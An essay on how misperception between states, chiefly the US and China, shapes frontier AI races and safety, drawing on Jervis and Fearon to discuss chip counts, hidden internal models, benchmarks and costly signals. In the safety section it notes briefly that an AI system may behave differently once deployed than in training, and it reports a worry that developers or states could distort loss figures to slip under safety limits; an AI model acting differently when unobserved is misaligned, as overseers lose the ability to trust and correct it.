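# Misperception between states as a source of uncertainty in AI development and safety

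## What governments must judge about each other's AI

Suppose a government is deciding whether to slow the training of a very capable AI system. Its safety researchers want six months to test the system before anyone makes it more capable. A rival state is building similar systems, and the government does not know how advanced they are or whether the rival would also slow down. If the rival is far behind, the government would lose little by waiting six months. If the rival is level and keeps going, it may gain a lead that the government cannot close.

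Guesses of this kind are an old subject in international relations, the study of how states deal with one another. Scholars there have often asked how wrong beliefs about a rival feed arms races and wars. The same questions now arise over frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. The government in the example has to estimate four things:

- what the rival's systems can do at present, including any it has not released;
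- how fast those systems are improving;
- what the rival aims to do with them, and whether it would accept mutual restraint, meaning a pace of development that safety work can keep up with;
- how the rival judges the government's own capabilities and aims.

Governments can easily overlook how other states will interpret their actions, and misjudging this can spoil an otherwise sound decision. Jervis (2001), in *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?*, notes that states that fear each other tend to suspect friendly gestures of being tricks to make them lower their guard. A pause in AI development that one side means as reassurance may look to the other like cover for secret work.

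### The states and firms involved

The United States and China, both nuclear powers, lead AI development, and outsiders can only estimate the gap between them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes a narrative in the United States that the two are already racing. In *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* (CBS News, 2026), analysts warn that the race could drive all of humanity "off a cliff".

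Private firms build most frontier AI and have long provided most of the funding. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, a 2021 article in the Texas National Security Review, cites an estimate of $5 billion for the Pentagon's AI research in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7 percent of its budget, and adds that private companies accounted for most AI investment. Companies therefore hold much of the information a foreign government would like to have, and their own government may not know all of it either. Executives also speak publicly about geopolitics. Rendall and colleagues report that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, has stressed the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". An official in Beijing has to decide whether such a statement is corporate lobbying or a clue to national policy.

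Other states matter too. Taiwan produces a large share of the world's advanced chips, and its status already causes tension between the two powers. Many other countries build no frontier systems but would still suffer from an accident or a war. Levy (1983), in *Misperception and the Causes of War*, counts mistaken beliefs about third states, as well as about the adversary, among the errors most relevant to war.

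### Misperception and things that resemble it

A misperception is a belief about another actor's capabilities or intentions that differs from the truth. If Washington believes that China's best model is a year behind America's when it is actually three months behind, that is a misperception, even if Washington's analysts weighed the evidence well. In *War and Misperception*, Jervis (1988) also counts misjudged consequences as misperceptions, and he separates whether a belief was true from whether it was reasonable. Robert Vansittart, a senior British diplomat, judged correctly soon after Hitler took power that Germany would rearm as fast as it could, but Jervis doubts that Vansittart reasoned any better than the officials who disagreed with him.

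Uncertainty means not knowing which of several possibilities is true. An intelligence agency that gives even odds on a rival being ahead or behind is uncertain but not mistaken. The cause is often private information, which one side knows about itself and the other cannot observe, such as the strength of an unreleased model. Deception is a deliberate attempt, not always successful, to create a misperception. For example, a state might publish weak test results while secretly running a stronger system.

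Governments can also disagree about what the same public evidence shows. Two governments might read the same published test scores, and one might conclude that the system could carry out a serious cyberattack while the other thinks the test measures very little. At least one of them would be wrong, even though nobody had hidden anything. Such disputes are likely with AI. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that assessments of its capabilities are imprecise and often wrong.

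In practice, these can be hard to tell apart. Jervis gives the example of an official who thinks a rival is *probably* aggressive. If the rival turns out to be peaceful, that alone does not show that the official judged badly, because a forecast made with 90% confidence should be wrong one time in ten.

### Biased minds or hidden facts

Jervis (1968) argues in *Hypotheses on Misperception* that even competent governments can misjudge a rival because decision-makers fit new information into the theories they already hold, especially when the information is ambiguous. He cites an experiment by the psychologists Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman in which subjects took much longer to recognise playing cards with the wrong colour, such as red spades, than ordinary ones, and at first sometimes mistook the odd cards for normal ones.

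Jervis does not think leaders are stupid to interpret new evidence in line with their existing beliefs. Nobody can revise a theory every time a single fact doesn't fit, and evidence about another state's intentions nearly always allows several readings. Jervis finds that Winston Churchill, who was right about Hitler, and Neville Chamberlain, who was wrong, both interpreted each German move to fit what they already believed.

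"Hypotheses on Misperception", a 1968 article by Robert Jervis, sets out fourteen hypotheses, three of which bear directly on AI. Decision-makers tend to see other states as more hostile than they are. They also tend to see other states as more centralised and coordinated than they are, so they may mistake one company's boast for state policy. And when they are not hiding their own intentions, they assume that others read those intentions correctly. Jervis developed the argument in his 1976 book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*.

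In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked whether states free of all such biases could still end up fighting. His puzzle is that war wastes resources, so there should always be some deal that both sides prefer. In his example, two states are dividing $100, and either can instead go to war, which costs each side $20 and gives each an even chance of winning everything. War is then worth $30 to each (half of $100, less $20), so any split from $31/$69 to $69/$31 leaves both better off than fighting. More generally, if the whole stake is worth 1, state A wins with probability *p*, and war costs the two states *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub>, then both prefer peace whenever A's share lies between *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> and *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>.

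Now let both states feel certain of victory. Each values war at $80, and no division of $100 gives both of them that much. But rational people with the same information should arrive at the same odds, so in Fearon's framework a disagreement like this has to come from private information. (If two sides look at identical facts and still disagree because the subject is too complicated, he calls that bounded rationality and sets it aside.)

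Private information is only part of the explanation, because both sides could gain by sharing what they know. But each also has reasons to misrepresent it. A weak state may exaggerate its strength to win concessions, and a strong one may hide its strength so that the other side cannot prepare. Their statements are therefore weak evidence, because if a particular statement earned gentler treatment, every state would make it, whether or not it was true. Governments can ask each other directly, and the United States and China held a dialogue on AI in 2026, but asking does not remove the reasons to mislead.

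A costly signal is a better guide to a state's intentions, because it is an act that a state with other intentions would find too great a sacrifice. However, acts that demand enough sacrifice to be convincing, such as mobilising troops, can themselves raise the risk of war.

Fearon's example is the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders were almost sure they would win. The Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. The two estimates add up to well over 100 percent. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved, and most historians who have studied the case think it would have settled for a compromise. But Japan could not persuade Russia just by saying its forces were good, because the Russians had no reason to believe it.

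Fearon describes a second route to war, the commitment problem, in which an acceptable deal exists but one side would later have a reason to break it. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies both mechanisms to the period before one state builds AI far beyond human ability, and presents the commitment problem as the more dangerous.

The two accounts imply different remedies. If the government in the opening example misjudges its rival out of habit, it can do a good deal to correct this on its own. Jervis suggests writing down in advance what evidence would count against the official view, and employing devil's advocates, preferably people who believe the unpopular theory. Collecting more intelligence might help less than expected, because analysts will fit it to the view they already have. If the misjudgment instead arises through Fearon's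 mechanism, devil's advocates cannot supply the missing facts. The government needs costly signals or verification (checking by inspection or technical means that the other party is keeping its promises), and the rival needs a way to reveal the truth without weakening itself.

A real case can fit more than one explanation. In July 1914 a German minister dismissed Russian warnings, writing that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". Fearon thinks the minister sensibly discounted warnings that Russia had every reason to give, whether or not it meant them. The dismissal is an equally good example of Jervis's first hypothesis, that officials tend to hear what they expect to hear.

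### The security dilemma

Courts and police can enforce agreements within a country, but no higher authority can enforce agreements between states. International relations scholars call this condition anarchy. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) argues that anarchy can prevent even states satisfied with the status quo from reaching goals they share.

A security dilemma arises when steps that one state takes to make itself safer make others less safe, and they respond in kind. Britain before the First World War needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but that navy could also seize German colonies and cut off German trade, whether or not Britain intended to. Similarly, AI systems that strengthen one country's cyber defences also help it break through another's, so a programme that one government sees as protective can look threatening to another.

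Fear of this kind narrows the choices officials consider. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 about building a railway near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Its author compared what would happen if only Britain built one, if only Russia did, and if both did, and favoured building. The author did not mention the possibility that neither would build.

A security dilemma does not require anyone to be mistaken. Jervis explains in his essay on the Cold War that a state may be certain its rival is peaceful today and still worry about the rival's next leader, and it cannot guarantee its own future conduct either. In the hardest version, which he calls a "deep" security dilemma, both sides would give up expansion in return for safety, but technology or shifting power puts safety out of reach, and better understanding would not help. Fearon objects that the dilemma alone does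 not explain war, because one must still explain why the frightened states failed to strike a deal. That seems right about war, but the objection is weaker when the worry is a race, and Fearon accepts that the dilemma may well foster arms races.

### The spiral model and the deterrence model

Jervis's 1976 book describes two models of how conflict grows. MIT OpenCourseWare's *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, a teaching handout on the book, describes them as opposite misperceptions. In the spiral model, states that want only security mistake each other for aggressors. One applies pressure and expects better behaviour, but the other becomes more hostile out of fear or anger, and the first concludes that it did not press hard enough. Charles Glaser's *The Security Dilemma Revisited* treats the security dilemma as the rational foundation of this model. In the deterrence model,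 a real aggressor underestimates the other side's strength or will. It sees concessions as weakness and demands more. The spiral model calls for conciliation and the deterrence model for firmness, and following the wrong one makes matters worse.

Jervis associates the spiral with the First World War and deterrence failure with the Second, but warns that neither war fits its model well. He also argues that people who debate the models mostly disagree about what the rival wants.

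Published evidence may leave a state's motives unclear. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, in its annual report to Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. The recommendation is consistent with two opposite readings. One adviser in Beijing could conclude that the United States wants dominance and would treat a Chinese pause as surrender, so China should speed up. Another could conclude that the Americans are afraid of being overtaken and that speeding up would confirm their fears, so China should show restraint and offer terms.

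Only evidence that fits one reading and not the other could decide between them. Jervis gives the example of Hitler, whose demands for ethnically German areas fit both the theory that he wanted to unite Germans and the theory that his ambitions had no limit. His takeover of Czechoslovakia fit only the second theory. The advisers in Beijing could test their readings by having China slow down and watching what Washington does, but the first adviser thinks slowing down is too dangerous.

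A state that assumes the worst about a nervous rival and builds up its arms can turn that rival hostile. Richard Perle, a former US assistant secretary of defense, argued that a country in doubt about Soviet intentions should build up its arms, because it would need them against an aggressor and would otherwise only have wasted money. Jervis offers this argument as an example of failing to see how one's own defences look to others. He prefers policies that combine firmness with reassurance and avoid disaster even if their assumptions prove wrong, though he concedes that nobody has fully worked out how to do this.

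### Why AI safety is at stake

Assuming the worst about a rival's AI wastes money and can also make AI less safe. Rendall and colleagues warn that striving to reach AGI first risks a race to the bottom on safety practices and regulation. Haste most endangers testing and alignment, which means making AI pursue the goals its makers intend. Alignment is unsolved. Developers can reward a system for what it does in training, but they largely don't know why it does it, and the system may behave differently once it is in use.

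Weapons programmes have skipped safety tests under pressure before. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* describes how the developers of the V-22 Osprey, an American military aircraft with tilting rotors, fell under schedule pressure and ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition. That condition later caused a crash in April 2000 that killed 19 service members. The pressure came from a funding deadline, so the example shows the effect of haste rather than of racing a foreign rival. But a government that believes a rival is close behind has at least as strong a reason to skip tests, even if that belief is false.

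## Estimating what a rival's AI can do

A government that fears a rival is close behind will find the rival's AI harder to assess than older weapons. American analysts sometimes badly misjudged Soviet bombers and missiles during the Cold War, even though cameras could find these weapons and each new one took factories and time to build. A trained AI model is a file, so satellites can't photograph it and a thief can steal all of it by copying it once. The number of copies that can run at the same time depends on how many chips the owner has, so counting chips is a natural place to start.

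Analysts start with the rival's chips and work towards an estimate of its military power. Along the way, they estimate how much computing the rival uses for training, how efficiently it uses that computing, what models it releases, how those models score on tests, and what its armed forces do with them. A mistake in an early estimate carries over into all the later ones.

### Chips and training runs

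Chips leave more traces than anything else in the chain. Analysts can read trade records and company accounts, and satellite images show the size of a data centre, its cooling equipment and its power supply. The images do not show which chips are inside or what they are being used for. Analysts will undercount if they miss smuggled chips or chips that a firm rents in a third country. They will overestimate the rival if they assume that every chip is training new models, because some chips sit idle waiting for electricity and many are used to serve customers.

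Overlooking some of a country's chips distorts a comparison of computing power more when that country has fewer of them. 虎嗅网's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology news site, cites an estimate that a leading American lab has computing power equal to 1.8 million of Nvidia's B300 chips, more than 36 times what the Chinese lab DeepSeek has. That implies at most 50,000 for DeepSeek. If DeepSeek had access to another 50,000 that nobody had counted, the ratio would fall to about 18, whereas missing 50,000 at the American lab would hardly change it.

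Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is much harder to see. Labs usually keep it secret from competitors, so outsiders estimate it from guesses about the number of chips, the length of the training run and the share of their top speed that the chips reach. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that public estimates for the company's Claude models have typically been too high. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, including some that were the most capable available.

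In *backslashN's Shortform* on LessWrong, backslashN (2026) noted that the figure covers all stages of training, and worried that plans to monitor AI by watching large computing clusters would miss dangerous models. A reply pointed out that the word "most" allows for the possibility that Anthropic's strongest models used more.

Anthropic's claim that it trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations deserves some weight. The company might have reasons to understate its training compute, since several American laws apply only to models above that threshold. But IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, wants a threshold ten times lower and expects it to cover more models from Anthropic than from most of its competitors. A company trying to escape regulation would be unlikely to ask for that.

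If Kaplan is right, overestimating one country's compute can lead to underestimating another country's prospects. An analyst in Washington who believed that a frontier model takes 10<sup>27</sup> operations would dismiss a Chinese lab that could run only 10<sup>26</sup>, although that lab might have all the compute it needs.

Totals can also mislead because some operations improve a model more than others. Training starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, and continues with reinforcement learning, which rewards it for doing tasks well. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimates that OpenAI used less than a tenth as much computing for o1's reasoning training as for GPT-4o's pretraining, yet o1 was far more capable than GPT-4o. An analyst who only added up operations would have seen almost no difference between the two models.

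### Two analysts and one chip count

Algorithmic efficiency is the amount of capability a lab gets from a given amount of computing. It rises when researchers find better ways to design models or choose training data. Outsiders see only what the researchers publish and must infer the rest. Epoch AI combines the trend in model capability with data on training compute to estimate statistically how much of the improvement came from more computing and how much from better software. If the compute figures for recent models are too high, as Kaplan suggests, this method will understate the contribution of software.

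Small disagreements about how fast efficiency grows soon become large ones. Suppose two analysts agree that a rival's best lab can spend 10<sup>25</sup> operations on a training run, now and for the next two years. One thinks efficiency grows threefold a year and the other thinks sixfold. After two years, the first expects the lab's training runs to be worth 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> of today's operations, and the second expects 36 × 10<sup>25</sup>. If their own country's best lab will be at 36 × 10<sup>25</sup> by then, the first analyst reports a fourfold lead and the second reports a tie.

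Their estimates differ by a factor of 2<sup>*t*</sup> after *t* years, so they would be eightfold apart after three years. At the first analyst's growth rate, the rival would need about 15 months to make up a fourfold deficit. One analyst would therefore tell the government that it has time for a six-month pause for safety testing, and the other would say that it has no lead to give up. Even a year of counting chips together might not resolve their disagreement.

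Both could also be wrong about where the rival's efficiency comes from. A lab can read foreign papers, hire foreign researchers, steal files, or train its model on a stronger model's answers (distillation). Analysts who ignore this borrowing will underestimate how fast the rival improves, while those who project past gains forward will overestimate it if the borrowing stops. American firms have been trying to block distillation.

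### Models that firms keep to themselves

Anyone can test a firm's released models, and the results give a minimum for what the firm can do. Kaplan's December post showed how far a firm's internal models can exceed that minimum. Anthropic rates its models on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a detailed Chinese account of the post, lists 179.4 for Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic has released, and 186.3 for a model Anthropic was using internally in November. The public Fable models gained 4.7 points between June and August. At that pace, the 6.9-point gap between the internal and public models equals about three months of progress.

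OpenAI also has an unreleased model that predicts text better than its best public one. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a post in which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitted that publishing such data gives competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand". Until the two companies published such data, an analyst in Beijing who judged American labs by their products would have underestimated them, with no way to know by how much.

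Outsiders sometimes learn that a hidden capability exists and very little else. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said in a joint statement that tests of their unreleased models had led each company to find weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They named no algorithm, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They said the findings pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer US standards designed to resist quantum computers.

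The Chinese government has to guess which of its own systems are exposed and how good a model must be to find the flaws. Because the dates are secret, it also cannot tell whether American intelligence agencies have known about the flaws for a week or for months, or whether they have used the time to read Chinese messages. The reassurance does not help much, since the US government would want to sound calm in either case.

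US agencies made it harder for other states to estimate what American AI can do. On 2 December, three federal bodies announced that "American SI companies have disclosed discoveries" and saw no immediate and widespread threat. On the same day, the National Security Agency, one of the three, called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information" in its own notice. The Rupture Brief reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements. "SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", which US agencies now use to mean AI in general, but a foreign reader could take it as a claim to have built AI far beyond human ability. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of conflicting warnings that rattled markets even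 within the US.

A frightened official in Beijing may now overestimate the American models. Before December, the official was more likely to underestimate them, because the discoveries were not apparent from the public models. The Americans have the same difficulty judging Chinese labs. The two companies pointed out that American labs are not the only ones doing research, and they have no way of knowing whether a Chinese lab has already found the same flaws and kept them secret.

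### What test scores leave out

Most comparisons between countries rest on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions or tasks. Benchmarks become less useful as scores approach the maximum. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions, GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. The newsletter Understanding AI explains that a model can hardly get above 93% without cheating, because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors. Near that ceiling, a strong model and a much stronger one get almost the same score, so the weaker country looks closer than it is.

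Other errors distort the score of a single model. A model will look more capable than it is if test questions have leaked into its training data, and less capable if testers give it poor tools or too little time. Even the comparison in Kaplan's post was uneven, since Anthropic tested Claude in its best internal set-up and OpenAI's models in the form available to the public. A foreign evaluator would normally have to test the public form too, and would tend to underestimate what a firm's own engineers can get out of a model.

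The statistical uncertainty in a model's score can be as large as the differences people argue about. Epoch AI scores Google's Gemini 3 Pro at about 154 on its index, with a range of 151.5 to 158.4. Two models whose scores differ by a few points might be equally capable.

Pachocki has proposed pretraining loss as a better common measure. It measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better, and it does not hit a ceiling as easily as a benchmark. But it misses everything a model learns after pretraining. According to 机器之心's account of Kaplan's objections, GPT-4o and o1 had nearly the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index. Kaplan also warns that a developer could make its loss look worse at almost no commercial cost, for example by changing how training ends. He worries that firms would do this to avoid a safety limit, but a state could also do it to seem weaker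 than it is.

Military use is even harder to judge. Armed forces publish some contracts and show off some equipment, but they keep quiet about how well their AI works in the field. A country with excellent chatbots may have done little to fit them into its command systems. Rendall and colleagues mention sceptics who argue that, in the economy, brilliant ideas still have to pass through procurement and production. Armies face the same delays, so public models can lead observers to overestimate a country's military strength.

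Cyberattacks are the main exception. They need no new vehicles or factories, and attackers try to leave no trace. Rendall and colleagues warn that a state could enter a confrontation without knowing that hackers had already compromised its systems. It would then have underestimated its rival until it was too late.

### The surprise over DeepSeek

In May 2024 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, said that the United States was probably two or three years ahead of China in AI. American export controls had kept the best chips from Chinese firms since 2022, and many people expected the controls to preserve that lead. On 20 January 2025, the Chinese firm DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through problems step by step before answering. It matched OpenAI's o1 on several mathematics and coding tests, only four months after OpenAI first showed a model of this kind. A week later, Nvidia's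 shares fell 17%, which took almost $600 billion off the company's value in a day.

Much of the shock came from the widely repeated claim that DeepSeek had built its model for under $6 million, a small fraction of what American labs were spending. That figure was for V3, the model from which DeepSeek made R1. In its technical report on V3, DeepSeek multiplied 2.788 million hours of chip time by an assumed rent of $2 an hour to get $5.576 million. DeepSeek stated in the report that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments. It also excluded salaries, the cost of buying the chips, and the further training that turned V3 into R1, which DeepSeek later put at $294,000.

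The figure was the cost of one successful training run, but people compared it with American companies' entire budgets. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that month that his company had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet for a few tens of millions of dollars. He thought DeepSeek had come close to American models seven to ten months older at a lower cost, but that the savings were far smaller than people claimed. Amodei competed with DeepSeek and supported export controls, so he had reasons to play down R1.

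Later tests mostly support him on the lag. NIST, the US standards agency, found in 2025 that DeepSeek's models were behind the best American ones. American labs had released newer models since R1 came out in January, though, so this does not show that people were wrong to be impressed by it at the time. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) repeated the evaluation with DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and found it about eight months behind.

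Americans thus made two opposite mistakes within a few weeks. Those who had trusted the chip controls underestimated how much a lab could do with fewer chips, and those who then took the $5.6 million at face value overestimated how efficient DeepSeek was. Either mistake could have shaped policy. A government that believes it is three years ahead may not bother to protect its models or to seek an agreement while it still has something to offer. If it instead believes its rival can match it for one or two percent of the cost, it may conclude that it has no time for safety work.

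### How far apart the United States and China are

Published estimates of the present gap disagree, partly because they measure different things. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), from ChinaTechNews, reports the view of Bloomberg Intelligence, a financial research group. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state newspaper China Daily, gives a smaller figure for the autumn. Two sources cover only hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a joint test of a Chinese model by the British and American government evaluators, and *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) is from UK AISI. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) gives the scores from the joint test. 虎嗅网 reports the ranking by Artificial Analysis, a private testing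 firm.

| Source | Date (2026) | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | April | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the best released US models, many tests | about 8 months |
| Bloomberg Intelligence | June | leading Chinese and US models | 6% |
| UK AISI | July | best open-weight and best closed models, hacking tasks | 4–7 months |
| UK AISI and CAISI | July | Kimi K3 and top US models, hacking tasks | 32.2% against 76.2% |
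| China Daily | October | leading Chinese and US models | around 3% |
| Artificial Analysis, in 虎嗅网 | 8 December | MiniMax-M4 and Claude Fable 5.2 | 47 points against 65 |

In January 2026, Epoch AI used its index to estimate that the Chinese lag had averaged seven months since 2023, with a range from four to fourteen. In late November, Ahmed (2026) suggested in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag could reach nine months, citing export controls and the crackdown on distillation.

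The choice of test explains most of the apparent drop in China's performance between October and December. China Daily reported a shortfall of 3% in October, while December's gap of 18 points is a shortfall of about 28%. But the Artificial Analysis ranking already showed a 12-point gap a little over a month before December's, with scores of roughly 46 and 58, or a shortfall of about 21%. The current version of that index gives 60% of its weight to questions that are not public and 55% to complex tasks in which a model works as an agent, and Chinese models do worse on these. Bloomberg Intelligence, by contrast, highlighted a Chinese model that had topped a ranking for agentic coding. The change of index also makes it risky to compare December's 18 points with the 4 points that 虎嗅网 gives for January.

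The rest is a real change. In that last stretch, the best American score rose by seven points and the best Chinese score by one. New models arrive in bursts, so the gap will look wider just after several American releases than just after a Chinese one.

A rival's lag in months can also shrink while its gap in points grows. If the best American score rises by one point a month, a rival six months behind trails by six points. If progress becomes twice as fast, the same six-month lag equals twelve points. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index rose almost twice as fast over the latest two years as over the two before. This may be why hacking results from the same month can look so different. In July, Kimi K3 scored less than half as much as the top American models, while UK AISI estimated that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, lagged by only four to seven months.

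UK AISI's December tests suggest that this lag has broadly held. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese firm Moonshot released in October, did about as well on three simulated networks as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, from June, though neither completed the hardest network. The lag in months is the more useful figure for a government worried about how soon a rival will have today's American capabilities, but the difference in ability matters more if the worry is what would happen in a conflict this week. That difference may be growing.

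Another limitation is that nearly all of the estimates compare only models the public can use. In November, Anthropic's internal models were about three months ahead of its released ones, so these comparisons may understate the American lead by that much. They could also overstate it if Chinese labs are holding back more. No Chinese lab has published figures like Kaplan's, and American officials who assume that China releases its best work do so out of habit, without evidence.

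## Reading what a rival intends

Even with an exact count of China's chips and models, American officials would have to guess what China's leaders want them for. Governments usually infer a rival's intentions from its leaders' statements, its spending, its military doctrine, and its actions. In AI, each of these clues is consistent with more than one intention.

Statements are the easiest clues to collect, but their purpose can be unclear. Rendall and colleagues quote Donald Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" It sounds like he is announcing a race, but politicians also say such things to please voters and investors. Translation is another problem because the Chinese term 通用人工智能 can mean either AGI or simply general-purpose AI. Translators can therefore disagree about whether an official document mentions AGI.

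Budgets give some evidence of what a rival intends, but they are hard to interpret because most AI spending is civilian. The defence analyst Paul Scharre argues that an arms race shows up as abnormal growth in the military spending of two or more states, and he finds spending on military AI far below that level, according to Kot's Oxford thesis, *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race* (2025). On the civilian side, Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* reports that four American companies (Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft) have announced $650 billion of AI spending for 2026. An official in Beijing could see this as commercial competition or as the industrial base for a bid for dominance.

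Military doctrine doesn't clearly reveal a state's intentions either. In a 2019 white paper, the Chinese government described war as becoming "intelligentized", with a growing role for AI. Kot traces this thinking back to the 1991 Gulf War, when the American victory convinced leaders of the People's Liberation Army (PLA) that information technology had changed warfare. An army would adopt such a doctrine whether it was planning conquest or afraid of being outclassed.

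A rival's conduct should be the best evidence of its intentions, but it is hard to interpret because governments are seldom consistent. Rendall and colleagues point out that Washington has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports, and has even allowed Nvidia's powerful H200 chips to go to China under certain conditions, which would be odd if the United States were racing China. Some conduct is also accidental. In *Beyond the AI Race*, an essay on relations between the two countries, the Tsinghua University scholar Xiao warns that a government may mistake a rival's malfunctioning AI system for a coordinated attack.

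### Cheap talk and costly signals

A statement is cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it and isn't bound by it. In 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, announced a plan for governing AI that called for "global solidarity". The announcement is weak evidence of China's intentions, because China would call for solidarity whether it sincerely wanted mutual restraint or was behind and hoped the leading country would slow down. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke may still be right to see a strong Chinese appetite for cooperation in steps like this one, as they do in The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025).

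A rival learns more from a costly signal, which a state with other intentions would lose by sending. Suppose a state offers to let foreign inspectors into its largest data centres for a year. If the rival believes the offer and slows down, the state gains 40 points. A state willing to accept mutual restraint loses 15 points, because the inspectors will pick up some commercial secrets. A state that secretly means to race loses 60, made up of the same 15 plus 45 for cancelling the training run it was planning to hide. The willing state makes the offer because it gains 25 points overall, while the racing state doesn't because it would lose 20.

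Suppose a state gains 40 points if its rival believes it will show restraint, and loses 1 point by giving a speech that promises it. The rival would learn nothing from the speech, because a state would gain from giving it whether or not it was willing to show restraint. An act can also be too damaging to serve as a signal. If the state had to close all its large data centres, at a loss of 70 points, it would refuse even if it was willing to show restraint.

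Real signals are less reliable. In a hypothetical group of 100 states, half are willing and half are racing. Domestic opposition stops a fifth of the willing states from inviting inspectors, and a tenth of the racing states invite them because they have found a way to cheat. A rival who sees a state invite inspectors can then be 89% confident that it is willing, since 40 of the 45 states that do so are. Only 10 of the 55 states that don't invite inspectors are willing, so silence is evidence of bad intentions, but a rival who treats it as proof will be wrong about those 10.

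The signal fails if racing states can easily hide a second site from the inspectors. Their extra loss from inspections might then fall from 45 points to 10, which leaves a racing state 15 points ahead, so it would make the offer too. The signal also fails if racing states gain more when the rival slows down. Leaders who expect the first superintelligence to bring lasting dominance might value a rival's slowdown at 200 points, and would readily accept a 60-point loss from inspections. The more leaders expect to gain from AI, the larger the loss a signal must involve to be convincing, and the fewer peaceful states can bear that loss.

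The rival must also have some idea of how much of a sacrifice the act is. A Chinese analyst who judged American labs by their public models would see an American pause as a large sacrifice, but an analyst who suspected that the labs had better models in reserve would think it much smaller.

### Telling military AI from civilian AI

Kot uses the term *dual-use distinguishability* for how easily a state can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. Military AI is harder to identify than a warship because an army and a bank can use the same model.

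The security dilemma gets worse when military AI work is hard to tell apart from civilian work. A state planning aggression can pass off military work as civilian, and a peaceful state cannot prove that its civilian work is harmless. A nervous rival may then treat the other state's whole AI industry as part of its armed forces. The rival may speed up its own work or try to hold the other state back, which that state has good reason to see as hostile.

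Earlier writers attributed the difficulty of reading a rival's intentions to the technology. Kot describes a framework by Alan Hickey, a geopolitics analyst at OpenAI, that covers what goes into a model, what it can do, who uses it for what, and how much civilian and military deployment overlap. With general-purpose AI, all four factors make intentions hard to read. Its chips and data suit almost any purpose, and the more capable a model is, the more easily users can switch it between tasks.

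Kot adds that foreign governments also consider features of the country, such as how far the state can direct its companies and how closely civilian and military industry are linked. In China, Xi Jinping has made "military-civil fusion", the pooling of civilian and military resources, a national strategy. Kot cites a study of 343 AI-related contracts that the PLA published in 2020, in which private technology companies made up about 61% of the 273 known suppliers. But according to official figures for 2016, less than 3.5% of relevant civilian firms took part in military development and production. Most Chinese firms may therefore have had nothing to do with the army, but a foreign government had no reliable way to tell which ones did.

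To test the idea, Kot follows American export controls on China from the 1950s to 2025 and uses their strictness to measure how threatening Washington found Chinese technology. The thesis predicts that controls tighten as Chinese industry appears more closely tied to the army and Chinese firms more subordinate to the state. Kot uses process tracing, which means following a chain of decisions within one case to check whether the supposed cause shaped them.

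The broad history is consistent with this. Under Mao, when the military dominated the Chinese economy, the United States banned nearly all trade. In the 1990s, after China's leaders had given private business more freedom, American officials tried to separate civilian buyers from military ones. One rule let firms sell China computers without a licence if their theoretical performance was no more than 7,000 units for civilian buyers or 2,000 for military buyers. As late as 2020, by one estimate, 98% of the controlled dual-use goods that Americans sold to China went without a licence.

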